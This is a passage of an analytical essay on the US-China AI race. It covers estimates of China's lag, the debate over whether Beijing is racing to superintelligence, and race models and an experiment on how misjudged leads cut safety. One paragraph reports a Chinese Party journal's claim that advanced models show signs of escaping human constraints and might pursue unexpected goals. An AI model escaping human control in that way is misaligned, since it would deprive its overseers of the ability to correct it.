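All these figures compare models that companies have released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model stronger than anything China had, from 24 February 2026. The company didn't announce it until 7 April, and then made it available only to selected users. scaling01 estimated from past trends that Chinese models would match it in about March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The same calculation put K3 about six months behind. The 11-month figure is larger because it measures the time until China reaches the best American model, while the six-month figure measures the time since American models were as good as K3. The 11-month figure is also a forecast, so it is much less certain.

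scaling01 also suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models, and that their more thorough safety testing might add another month to the true lead. If so, the usual comparison of release dates makes careful companies look slower than they are. A company that spends an extra month on tests loses a month of measured lead, although its rival has not gained any ability. Someone who saw the lead shrink for this reason might conclude, wrongly, that there was no time for testing.

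Computing power is missing from the figures too. DeepSeek admitted that it could not offer V4 Pro to most of its customers because it had too few chips. If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run many times more copies has an advantage, whether it uses them for research or anything else.

The side with weaker models can still lead in adoption. Horowitz argued that cheap, open models that are good enough may spread faster than the best ones, and that Chinese models already had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A model's popularity is only loosely related to its quality. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model of its time, yet in its first month people downloaded it only a tenth as often as they had downloaded DeepSeek's R1.

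In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the present lag may be less useful for deciding whether American companies can safely slow down than what the lag would become if they released new models more slowly. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and how much from American models and smuggled or rented American chips. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, they would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. Otherwise, they could catch up within months.

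The estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, one of the few pieces of evidence on this, implies that distillation gained them about three to six months, a large part of their position but far from all of it. But they estimated the effect of losing access while American companies kept going at full speed, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a slowdown.

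## The belief that China is racing to superintelligence

Many Americans believe that China is racing the United States to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) and would then go on to *superintelligence*. AGI usually means AI that matches or beats people at almost every intellectual task, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. This belief is an estimate of what the Chinese government wants from AI, which testers can't measure the way they measure what a Chinese model does. The belief in the late 1950s that Soviet leaders wanted hundreds of ICBMs as soon as possible was also an estimate of intent.

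The best-known official endorsement came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It proposed two measures, neither concerned with safety: multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Defense Department's top priority rating for the supplies the project would need. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

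### What the Commission knew about Chinese plans

The original Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany had a similar project, but the Commission did not describe a Chinese equivalent. On the day the Commission's 793-page annual report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched it for evidence of Helberg's claim. According to Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the report mentioned AGI only in the passages that recommended racing to build it.

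The Commission did have plenty of evidence that China wanted a strong AI industry:

- In 2017 the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two months earlier a Google program had beaten the best Chinese player at the board game Go, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment".
- In 2024 it announced "AI+", an initiative to spread AI through the ordinary economy.
- State-led investment in computer chips had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a new fund had raised another $47.5 billion.
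- A programme to build data centres in western China, where electricity is cheap, had received about $6.2 billion from the government and more than $28.4 billion from other sources.

A country would do all of this whether it was racing to AGI or wanted AI for its factories and army, so the evidence does little to show which was true of China.

Some of the Commission's other findings are evidence against a crash programme. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024, and the head of Baidu, one of the largest, complained that there were "too many" and that they wasted computing power. A government in a hurry would probably have given its scarce chips to a few of them. The Chinese government instead made companies pass a security review and prepare at least 20,000 questions to test whether their models gave politically safe answers. The Commission also reported that Chinese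 companies were one to two years behind in AI models and about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processor chips.

The chapter's nearest thing to a precedent is Project 596, the national effort that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. It shows that China can run such a programme, but not that it was running one in 2024.

Lovely also pointed out that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion in 2024 money. That was only slightly above a commercial forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese market, so he thought the target suggested normal industrial growth. This argument is weaker than his first, because the plan was seven years old and a government with a secret programme would not reveal it in an industrial target. Lovely was right that the Commission had not shown that China was racing, though he did not claim to know that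 it wasn't.

### The case that Americans have misread China

In a 2025 paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the idea of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reprints the passage. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of this story come almost entirely from the West. In his view, the real race to AGI is between American companies.

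Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke set out evidence for this view in The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. When Chinese models caught up with Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting the use of AI in industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major state investment in a project to build AGI.

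Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation from May 2026, adds that China's AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's chief planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that spread through a whole economy, with no race for one country to win. The funding gap is also large. Zhipu, a Chinese company that says it wants to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion from private funding and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

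Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and the United States, makes a similar case in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society. He writes that American technology companies had committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027, while China was building only a fraction as much. China was instead putting AI to use. It accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots, and more than 100 million people a day used one Chinese chatbot.

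Graylin's best evidence concerns chips. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, the Chinese government made companies seek approval before buying them. Remarks by the American Commerce Secretary suggested that by the spring of 2026 Nvidia had not sold any there. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would have taken every chip it could get. But Beijing may have been protecting its own chipmakers so that it would depend less on the United States later. The episode is therefore good evidence that China was not sprinting to AGI, but it does little to rule out a longer contest.

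Graylin also compares the situation to a *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, though each can catch a hare alone. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, while China collects hares by applying AI in industry. The comparison assumes, without proving it, that neither country can build superintelligence alone. People who want the United States to race believe that one country can, and if they are right, the game is not a stag hunt.

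Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned against an erroneous "bomber-missile gap" assessment of China. He spent his last years in uniform trying to get the American military to adopt AI faster, so he had no obvious reason to play down the competition. His comparison fits the reasoning behind the belief that China is racing to superintelligence, since the estimators of the 1950s also inferred a crash programme from what they thought a rival must want.

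The comparison with the missile gap fits less well in other respects. The Soviets had only about four ICBMs on launchers in 1961, whereas Chinese companies have released models months behind the best American ones. Satellite photographs of the launch sites also ended the belief in a missile gap, but photographs can't show whether Chinese leaders want superintelligence.

### The case that China is racing, or soon could be

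The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. By late 2026 Chinese laboratories were also talking openly about AI that improves itself, which might lead from AGI to superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

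These statements show that at least some people in China are trying to build AGI. They are weaker evidence about the government, and the companies may not mean quite what Americans do by "AGI". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies were starting to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Several prominent Chinese scientists also think that AGI will need a body to act in the physical world, so they doubt that ever larger language models will lead to it. According to the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), the heads of Chinese laboratories, unlike their American counterparts, do not write long essays about the dangers of superintelligence.

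Chinese labs have been releasing models quickly. In a September essay on AI and global governance, the Chinese commentator Zhou (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, the final version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in August, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Zhou describes an escalating "model race" in which the gap between China and the United States keeps narrowing. Talk of a race is therefore not confined to the West, though Zhou means competition over models, energy and profits and does not mention a race to superintelligence.

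Fast releases are also weak evidence of what the state is doing, because Chinese laboratories compete mainly with one another. Graylin notes that before January 2025, neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved. But he concedes that the Chinese state can direct the companies when it sees a critical national interest, and that it has recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips. The American intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment describes a coordinated, national-level strategy, according to The Cipher Brief.

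State support has also grown. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The travel advice matters because secrecy is one sign of an arms race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count the lack of nuclear-style secrecy as evidence that China and the United States are not yet in an arms race.

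The most serious argument is that Chinese leaders could decide on a crash programme in a single meeting, and foreign analysts might not find out for months. The official language has already changed slightly. China's five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which goes beyond the AI+ plan but commits the government to very little.

But deciding to race would not give China more chips or data centres. A crash programme would have to concentrate computing power in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted effort to do so. The Commission did describe a national network, still under construction in 2024, that would pool computing power from data centres across China. Its stated purpose was to give many users access, but the government could presumably redirect some of that computing power. China could therefore start racing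 at short notice, but it would start with far less computing power than the United States has.

People disagree partly because they use the word "racing" to mean different things. Chinese companies are clearly trying to match the best American models, and some of them want AGI. But there is no good public evidence that the Chinese government has a crash programme to reach AGI before the United States, and its spending and its treatment of foreign chips are evidence against one. Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

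### Whether anything could disprove a hidden programme

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI programme, thought it unwise to wait for evidence. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. In May, according to The Washington Times (2025), he said he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain" and added, "We should assume that at all times."

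Kuiken had some grounds for this. DeepSeek had just surprised nearly everyone, and companies do keep models to themselves for a time. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, also pointed out that China has models it has not made public, but he concluded that the true gap might be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. American companies have also held back models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If both sides hold back their best models for about as long, the true gap is roughly the same as the public one.

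Kuiken's assumption may be prudent as a rule for planning, but it has a serious flaw as a belief about China, because no evidence could count against it. Someone who held it would take a strong Chinese model as proof that China was advanced, and a weak one as a sign that China was still hiding its best. Team B treated missing evidence of Soviet submarine detection in much the same way.

A failed search for a secret Chinese AGI programme should lower an analyst's estimate of the chance that one exists. Suppose the analyst starts at 20 per cent, and a year of searching would have a 40 per cent chance of finding some trace of a programme if there were one. If the search finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 13 per cent, or (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8). Someone who assumes that the programme is always too well hidden to find has in effect changed the 40 per cent to zero, so their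 estimate stays at 20 per cent however many searches fail.

A large Chinese lead would be hard to hide for long, however. Building one would take chips and electricity, and the companies would have a strong commercial reason to release the results. If Chinese laboratories had been a year ahead of their published models in May 2025, some of their later releases should have jumped ahead of the American ones. Through 2026 they stayed months behind on most measures, and DeepSeek was short of chips even for its customers. This evidence does not rule out a small military project, but it makes a hidden Chinese lead unlikely.

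Kuiken put the cost of the American programme at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. Even the higher figure is less than 4 per cent of what Graylin says American companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in a single year. The programme's main effect might therefore have been political, since it would have committed the government to getting there first.

When Axios asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. He acknowledged that there were risks the country would have to confront along the way. But he did not address whether any government would be in control. His fellow commissioner Randall Schriver was more worried that Americans would be "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

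### Who gains from the belief

AI companies have cited the race with China when asking for money, contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer traces the practice to at least 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". No such project has come to light in the nine years since.

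The argument has since become routine:

- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the administration's AI plan, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.
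- A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China win.

Opponents of regulation have also relied on this belief. A website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz said in 2024 that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but companies had also complained about cost and legal liability, so it is unclear how much the argument about China affected his decision. Lawfare reports that advertisements in favour of stopping states from regulating AI also said "we can't let China get the upper hand". Helberg, who told Reuters that China was racing, was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a large defence contractor.

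Still, a claim can be true even when the people making it stand to gain from it. During the missile gap, the Army and Navy stood to gain from low estimates of Soviet missiles, and their estimates were the closest to the truth. But an interest in a claim makes a person's word weaker evidence for it. If a company would warn about China whether or not China was racing, its warning is almost no evidence that China is racing, and the claim needs other support.

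There are also signs that many people sincerely hold the belief. Biden administration officials privately told reporters that they had calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead. They restricted chip exports, which cost Nvidia, one of the most valuable American companies, some of its sales. Companies that accept there is a race also disagree about how to win it. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia argues that the United States wins by selling its technology to the world. If the industry had agreed on the belief only as a pretext, companies would probably not use it to argue for opposite policies.

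The sceptics have interests too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The article discloses both this funding and the foundation's support for research groups that seem to have shaped Biden's policy of restricting China. Graylin has built his career on business between the US and China, and Ó hÉigeartaigh wants the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. Their arguments should be checked against the evidence just as Wang's and Altman's should.

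### What official Chinese texts say about superintelligence and American aims

Superintelligence became a more common subject in China's official press during 2026. In January, People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, published a conversation with Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. By September, Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the same dangers that worried researchers at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

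The strongest statement appeared on 16 November in an essay on global AI governance in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. In an "intelligence explosion", the essay says, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

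The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay that also covers faked recordings, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries. An extract on Qiushi's website (2026) calls for red lines on safety, human control of AI at all times, and room for industry to experiment. It does not propose slowing down. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

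The essay is therefore modest evidence about whether China is racing. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence has a reason not to hurry towards it. But it might also conclude that it should build the first one itself, as some Americans who share the fear have concluded. The timing also suggests a diplomatic purpose, since the essay came out three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of the meeting gave little detail.

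The same essay sets out an official Chinese view of American aims without naming the United States. Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of treating AI as a security matter in every respect, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. The essay blames them for falling trust between the great powers, which it says has held back cooperation on military AI and risk assessment. Zhou similarly describes the $500 billion Stargate data centre project as an attempt to secure the American advantage.

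China has an interest in this account because it wants the export controls lifted. But Chinese analysts have little need to guess at American intentions, since the US government began its 2025 AI plan by announcing a race for "global dominance". They could still overestimate how single-minded the Americans are. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and the administration has allowed some exports of advanced chips to China.

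Rendall and colleagues warn that if Chinese leaders take the American language literally, they may decide that they have to race as well. The language may already have weakened the people in China who favour caution. The researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out, and heard a Chinese participant complain that its first line made it very hard for those in China arguing for safety guardrails.

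## What models and experiments say about racing on mistaken beliefs

Historical records seldom show what a government or company would have done if it had known the truth about its rival. A researcher using a mathematical model can change one belief, keep everything else the same and calculate the result. But that result depends on what the researcher assumes about the imaginary competitors.

### A race between two teams

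Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. With two teams, it works as follows:

1. Each team has a fixed capability *c*, which stands for its skill and resources.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the higher score builds its AI first and wins.
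4. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team does not care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that one team leads by *D* and chooses safety *s*. If the follower lets it win, the follower can expect a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and it can then expect a payoff of about *s* − *D*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

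*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, the highest safety at which the follower has no reason to overtake. If *D* is larger than *e*, the leader can choose complete safety. The paper gives the same formula, as do Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

A short lead is dangerous in this model. With *e* at 0.5, a leader 0.4 ahead chooses a safety of 0.8, and one 0.2 ahead chooses 0.4. If the teams are exactly level, they abandon all precautions and disaster is certain.

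### What a mistaken belief costs

The calculations below extend Armstrong and colleagues' formula to teams that are wrong about their lead, a case their paper does not cover.

If enmity is 0.5 and the true lead is 0.4, a leader that knows its lead chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. A leader that believes it is only 0.2 ahead chooses 0.4, and the risk rises to 60 per cent. It gains nothing from the extra risk, because it would have won anyway. The leader's expected payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the follower's from 0.4 to 0.2.

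During the missile gap, many Americans made the bigger mistake of thinking they were falling behind when they were ahead. To cover that case, the model must also include the follower's choice. A follower chooses a safety level equal to the leader's minus the lead, which keeps just enough pressure on the leader to stop it from relaxing. The table shows what a team that is actually 0.4 ahead would do under different beliefs.

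| What the leading team believes | Safety it chooses | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It is 0.4 ahead (correct) | 0.8 | 20% |
| It is 0.2 ahead | 0.4 | 60% |
| The teams are level | 0 | 100% |
| It is 0.2 behind | 0.2 | 80% |
| It is 0.4 behind | 0.4 | 60% |

In the model, the most dangerous mistake is to think the race is level. A team that believes it is far behind has less to gain from cutting corners, so a large overestimate of a rival can do less harm than a moderate one. This may not apply to the missile gap, because the race in the model ends when one team wins, whereas a country with too few missiles in 1959 could still build more in 1960.

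In the opposite error, the true lead is 0.2 but the leader believes it is 0.4, so it chooses a safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The follower can overtake with a safety of just under 0.6, which gives it a better payoff than the 0.4 it could expect if it let the leader win. The risk of disaster is then about 40 per cent instead of 60, but the leader loses the race and its expected payoff falls from 0.4 to about 0.3.

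In this example, the leader's overconfidence makes everyone safer, but only because the follower can see how much safety the leader has chosen. If the follower can't see this and assumes that the leader knows the true lead, it expects a close race, chooses a safety of 0.2 and wins easily. The risk of disaster is then 80 per cent, higher than if the leader had known the truth.

These figures also bear on the argument that a planner in doubt should hurry. Suppose a leader knows only that its lead is either 0.2 or 0.4, and that its rival can see its safety level. It loses 0.4 if it rushes unnecessarily and 0.1 if it is caught unprepared. If *p* is the chance that the lead is the shorter one, hurrying is worthwhile only when 0.1*p* is greater than 0.4(1 − *p*), so the leader should hurry only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its lead is short. With enmity at its maximum of 1, the two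 losses are equal and the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The estimators of the 1950s, who counted only the money, could accept a much lower threshold.

The model cannot show that overestimates reduce safety in reality, because Armstrong and colleagues assume two of the causal steps: that a team which feels threatened will speed up, and that extra speed always reduces safety.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

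Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about teams' capabilities can raise the danger. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum makes capability more important, because cutting corners then makes up for less of the typical difference between teams.

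The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because each team expects to win about half the time, and cutting safety would improve its chances only a little while making its own victory more dangerous. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that release similar models a few months apart now know much more about themselves and one another.

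A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but a weak team usually loses to a stronger and more careful one. When every team's capability is public, even two strong teams will take large risks if they are close. Making capabilities public is therefore more dangerous when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, but it can be safer when enmity is low and skill matters little.

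An ignorant team in this model knows that it doesn't know and weighs the possibilities correctly, unlike a mistaken team, which acts confidently on a wrong number. The paper's warning about information therefore doesn't justify leaving a false alarm uncorrected. If the leader is 0.4 ahead but thinks it is 0.2 ahead, telling it the truth cuts the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a national project to build AGI spend significant intelligence resources on measuring Chinese progress, because leaders who wrongly believe they are in a race, or misjudge how close it is, could take risks that lead to catastrophe. This is good advice if the rival is far behind, but the same model predicts that the project would cut back further on safety if intelligence agencies found that the rival was level.

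Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that can warn others about a hazardous capability only after it has verifiable evidence of the capability. A rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and bring forward its own research. Paying laboratories to report hazards produces more warnings but makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Ding finds that adding a narrower, confidential channel can greatly reduce this effect.

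Lowering the stakes is a safer remedy, because in the original model less enmity always means less risk. Bova and colleagues studied a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits. If companies pledged half their winnings and valued the donations as highly as money they kept, an enmity of 0.5 would act like one of 0.25. A leader that wrongly believed it was only 0.2 ahead would then choose a safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4, so its mistake would do much less damage. Few companies would value donations that highly, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

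### Races that depend partly on luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dispute the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Research involves luck, so they let the weaker team win sometimes. If one team's score is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. They call *m* the *decisiveness* of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a team wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20.

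The more luck matters, the less a team gains from cutting corners. Even two teams that know they are level may then keep their precautions, while in the original model they would drop them all. Public knowledge also has a benefit, because a team that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above about 6.

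The plain-language summary *Information in risky technology races* concludes that information poses no danger unless the race is highly decisive. It adds that public knowledge keeps competitors from wrongly believing they are behind, and it warns readers not to rely too much on any one model, including its own.

They cite the missile race of the 1950s as a historical example of such a mistake. They argue that the United States chose a risky strategy because it believed it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its true strength. But the United States built nearly all of its ICBMs after it corrected the mistake, and Khrushchev had little reason to reveal his weakness.

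The Space Race fits their argument better. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme little priority, and the United States hurried after Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviets were ahead. It was reacting to true information about a close rival. One or two well-chosen cases are not enough to test a model, though they can illustrate it.

Competitors can also be wrong about how decisive a lead would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress may increase risk, because people who believe it will expect to gain more from cutting corners. AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another within months, which suggests that a small lead in released models gives little lasting advantage. Those who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner lasting dominance would reply that the final stage will be different. Two people can therefore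 agree on how far behind China is and still disagree about whether a short lead justifies taking risks.

### When a disaster is worse than defeat

In the original model, a disaster is never worse for a team than the worst possible defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit and examines when two self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, can be many times the value of a safe win.

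Suppose that the states are level, the winner takes everything and the outcome depends only slightly on luck. Their formulas then give three possibilities:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other does, and to race if the other does.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each state prefers to pause even if the other races.

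In the middle case, both states would be better off if they paused, but neither wants to pause alone, so the problem is one of trust. This contradicts the common claim that racing is always in a state's interest, though Roussel and colleagues concede that current conditions still favour competition.

Their formulas can also be used to study mistaken beliefs about the lead, though they do not do this themselves. Suppose that *C* is 5 and one state is 0.2 ahead. The leader then does best to pause whatever its rival does, and once it pauses, the rival does best to pause as well. If the leader overestimates its rival and thinks the race is level, it will pause only if it trusts the rival to do the same.

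Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier to sustain. They leave uncertainty about who is ahead to later work, and only conjecture that it would also favour a moratorium. That is plausible if the race is highly decisive. It may not hold in a race where luck matters more, because Emery-Xu and colleagues found that secrecy about capabilities was the more dangerous condition there.

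The exact thresholds deserve little confidence because the 15 per cent risk is a rough estimate from surveys in which researchers disagreed widely, and nobody knows how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. The paper's more useful result is that the perceived severity of a disaster can matter as much as the perceived lead.

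### Mistakes about a rival's intentions and safety

A state or company may know exactly how capable its rival is and still misjudge what the rival will do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. In one version, each would rather stop if the other did, but thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. News that one company has stopped also takes time to reach the other. If trust is low enough, both companies race until disaster comes, even if neither is crazy.

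This is close to the belief that China will race to superintelligence whatever the United States does. If American leaders held that belief firmly enough, they would see no point in slowing down, and better measurements of Chinese models would not change their minds.

When trust is moderate, faster news about a rival's decisions can tempt each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. If the news travels fast enough, stopping early becomes attractive again. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let companies pause and resume, and add a delay before anyone can see a rival's internal progress. A longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, since a company can build a bigger secret lead before its rival responds. Hidden models can therefore cause haste even if nobody overestimates them, because each side has to allow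 for what the other might be doing.

Competitors may also be too sure that they are more careful than their rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds this belief to a model of a race to AGI. Each side's extra incentive to go first equals the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the chances it gives itself and its rival of avoiding one. If a disaster would do harm worth 10, and a government thinks its own AI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, winning is worth an extra 2 to that government. If both governments think they are safer, at least one is wrong, but both have a stronger reason to hurry. Greater concern about disaster then intensifies the race, the opposite of what Roussel and colleagues find for states that share a view of the risk.

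### An experiment on falling behind

All these models describe how calculating competitors would behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played the head of a company in a technology race against one other person.

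In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Players also earned points:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

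From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. The share was 64 per cent in the group with the lowest maximum risk. It was 56 per cent both when the maximum was 60 per cent and when it was 90, even though at 90 per cent two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, while two who always chose Safe could expect 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that a higher risk would make people more careful and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. If both players had last chosen Safe, a player might have an even chance of choosing Unsafe next, rising to about 65 per cent if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead.

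The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Using a statistical model, Fernández Domingos and Han estimate that after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn an even chance into 57 per cent. The result was barely significant by the usual statistical standard (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when they left the player's first choice out of the model (*p* = 0.113).

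The pattern also reversed after players had themselves chosen Unsafe, when those who were ahead took more risks. In simpler analyses that did not separate players by their previous choice, those who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance. Part of the explanation may be that choosing Unsafe had put players ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their findings about position were exploratory and do not establish cause and effect.

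The game also differs from the race Armstrong and colleagues described. A setback hurt only the winner, so players did not have to fear a disaster caused by their rival. The prize was £2, and Unsafe always earned more in the current round, so some people may have chosen it for the points without thinking about the race.

Most importantly, players saw the true state of the race after every round, including both players' progress and latest choices. The experiment therefore tests the effect of being behind, not of wrongly believing it. People who are convinced they are behind may well act like people who really are, but those who know their information is poor might discount it. Researchers could test this by giving players imperfect reports of the gap and comparing players in the same true position who received different reports.

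## Whether fear of China has shortened safety work at AI companies

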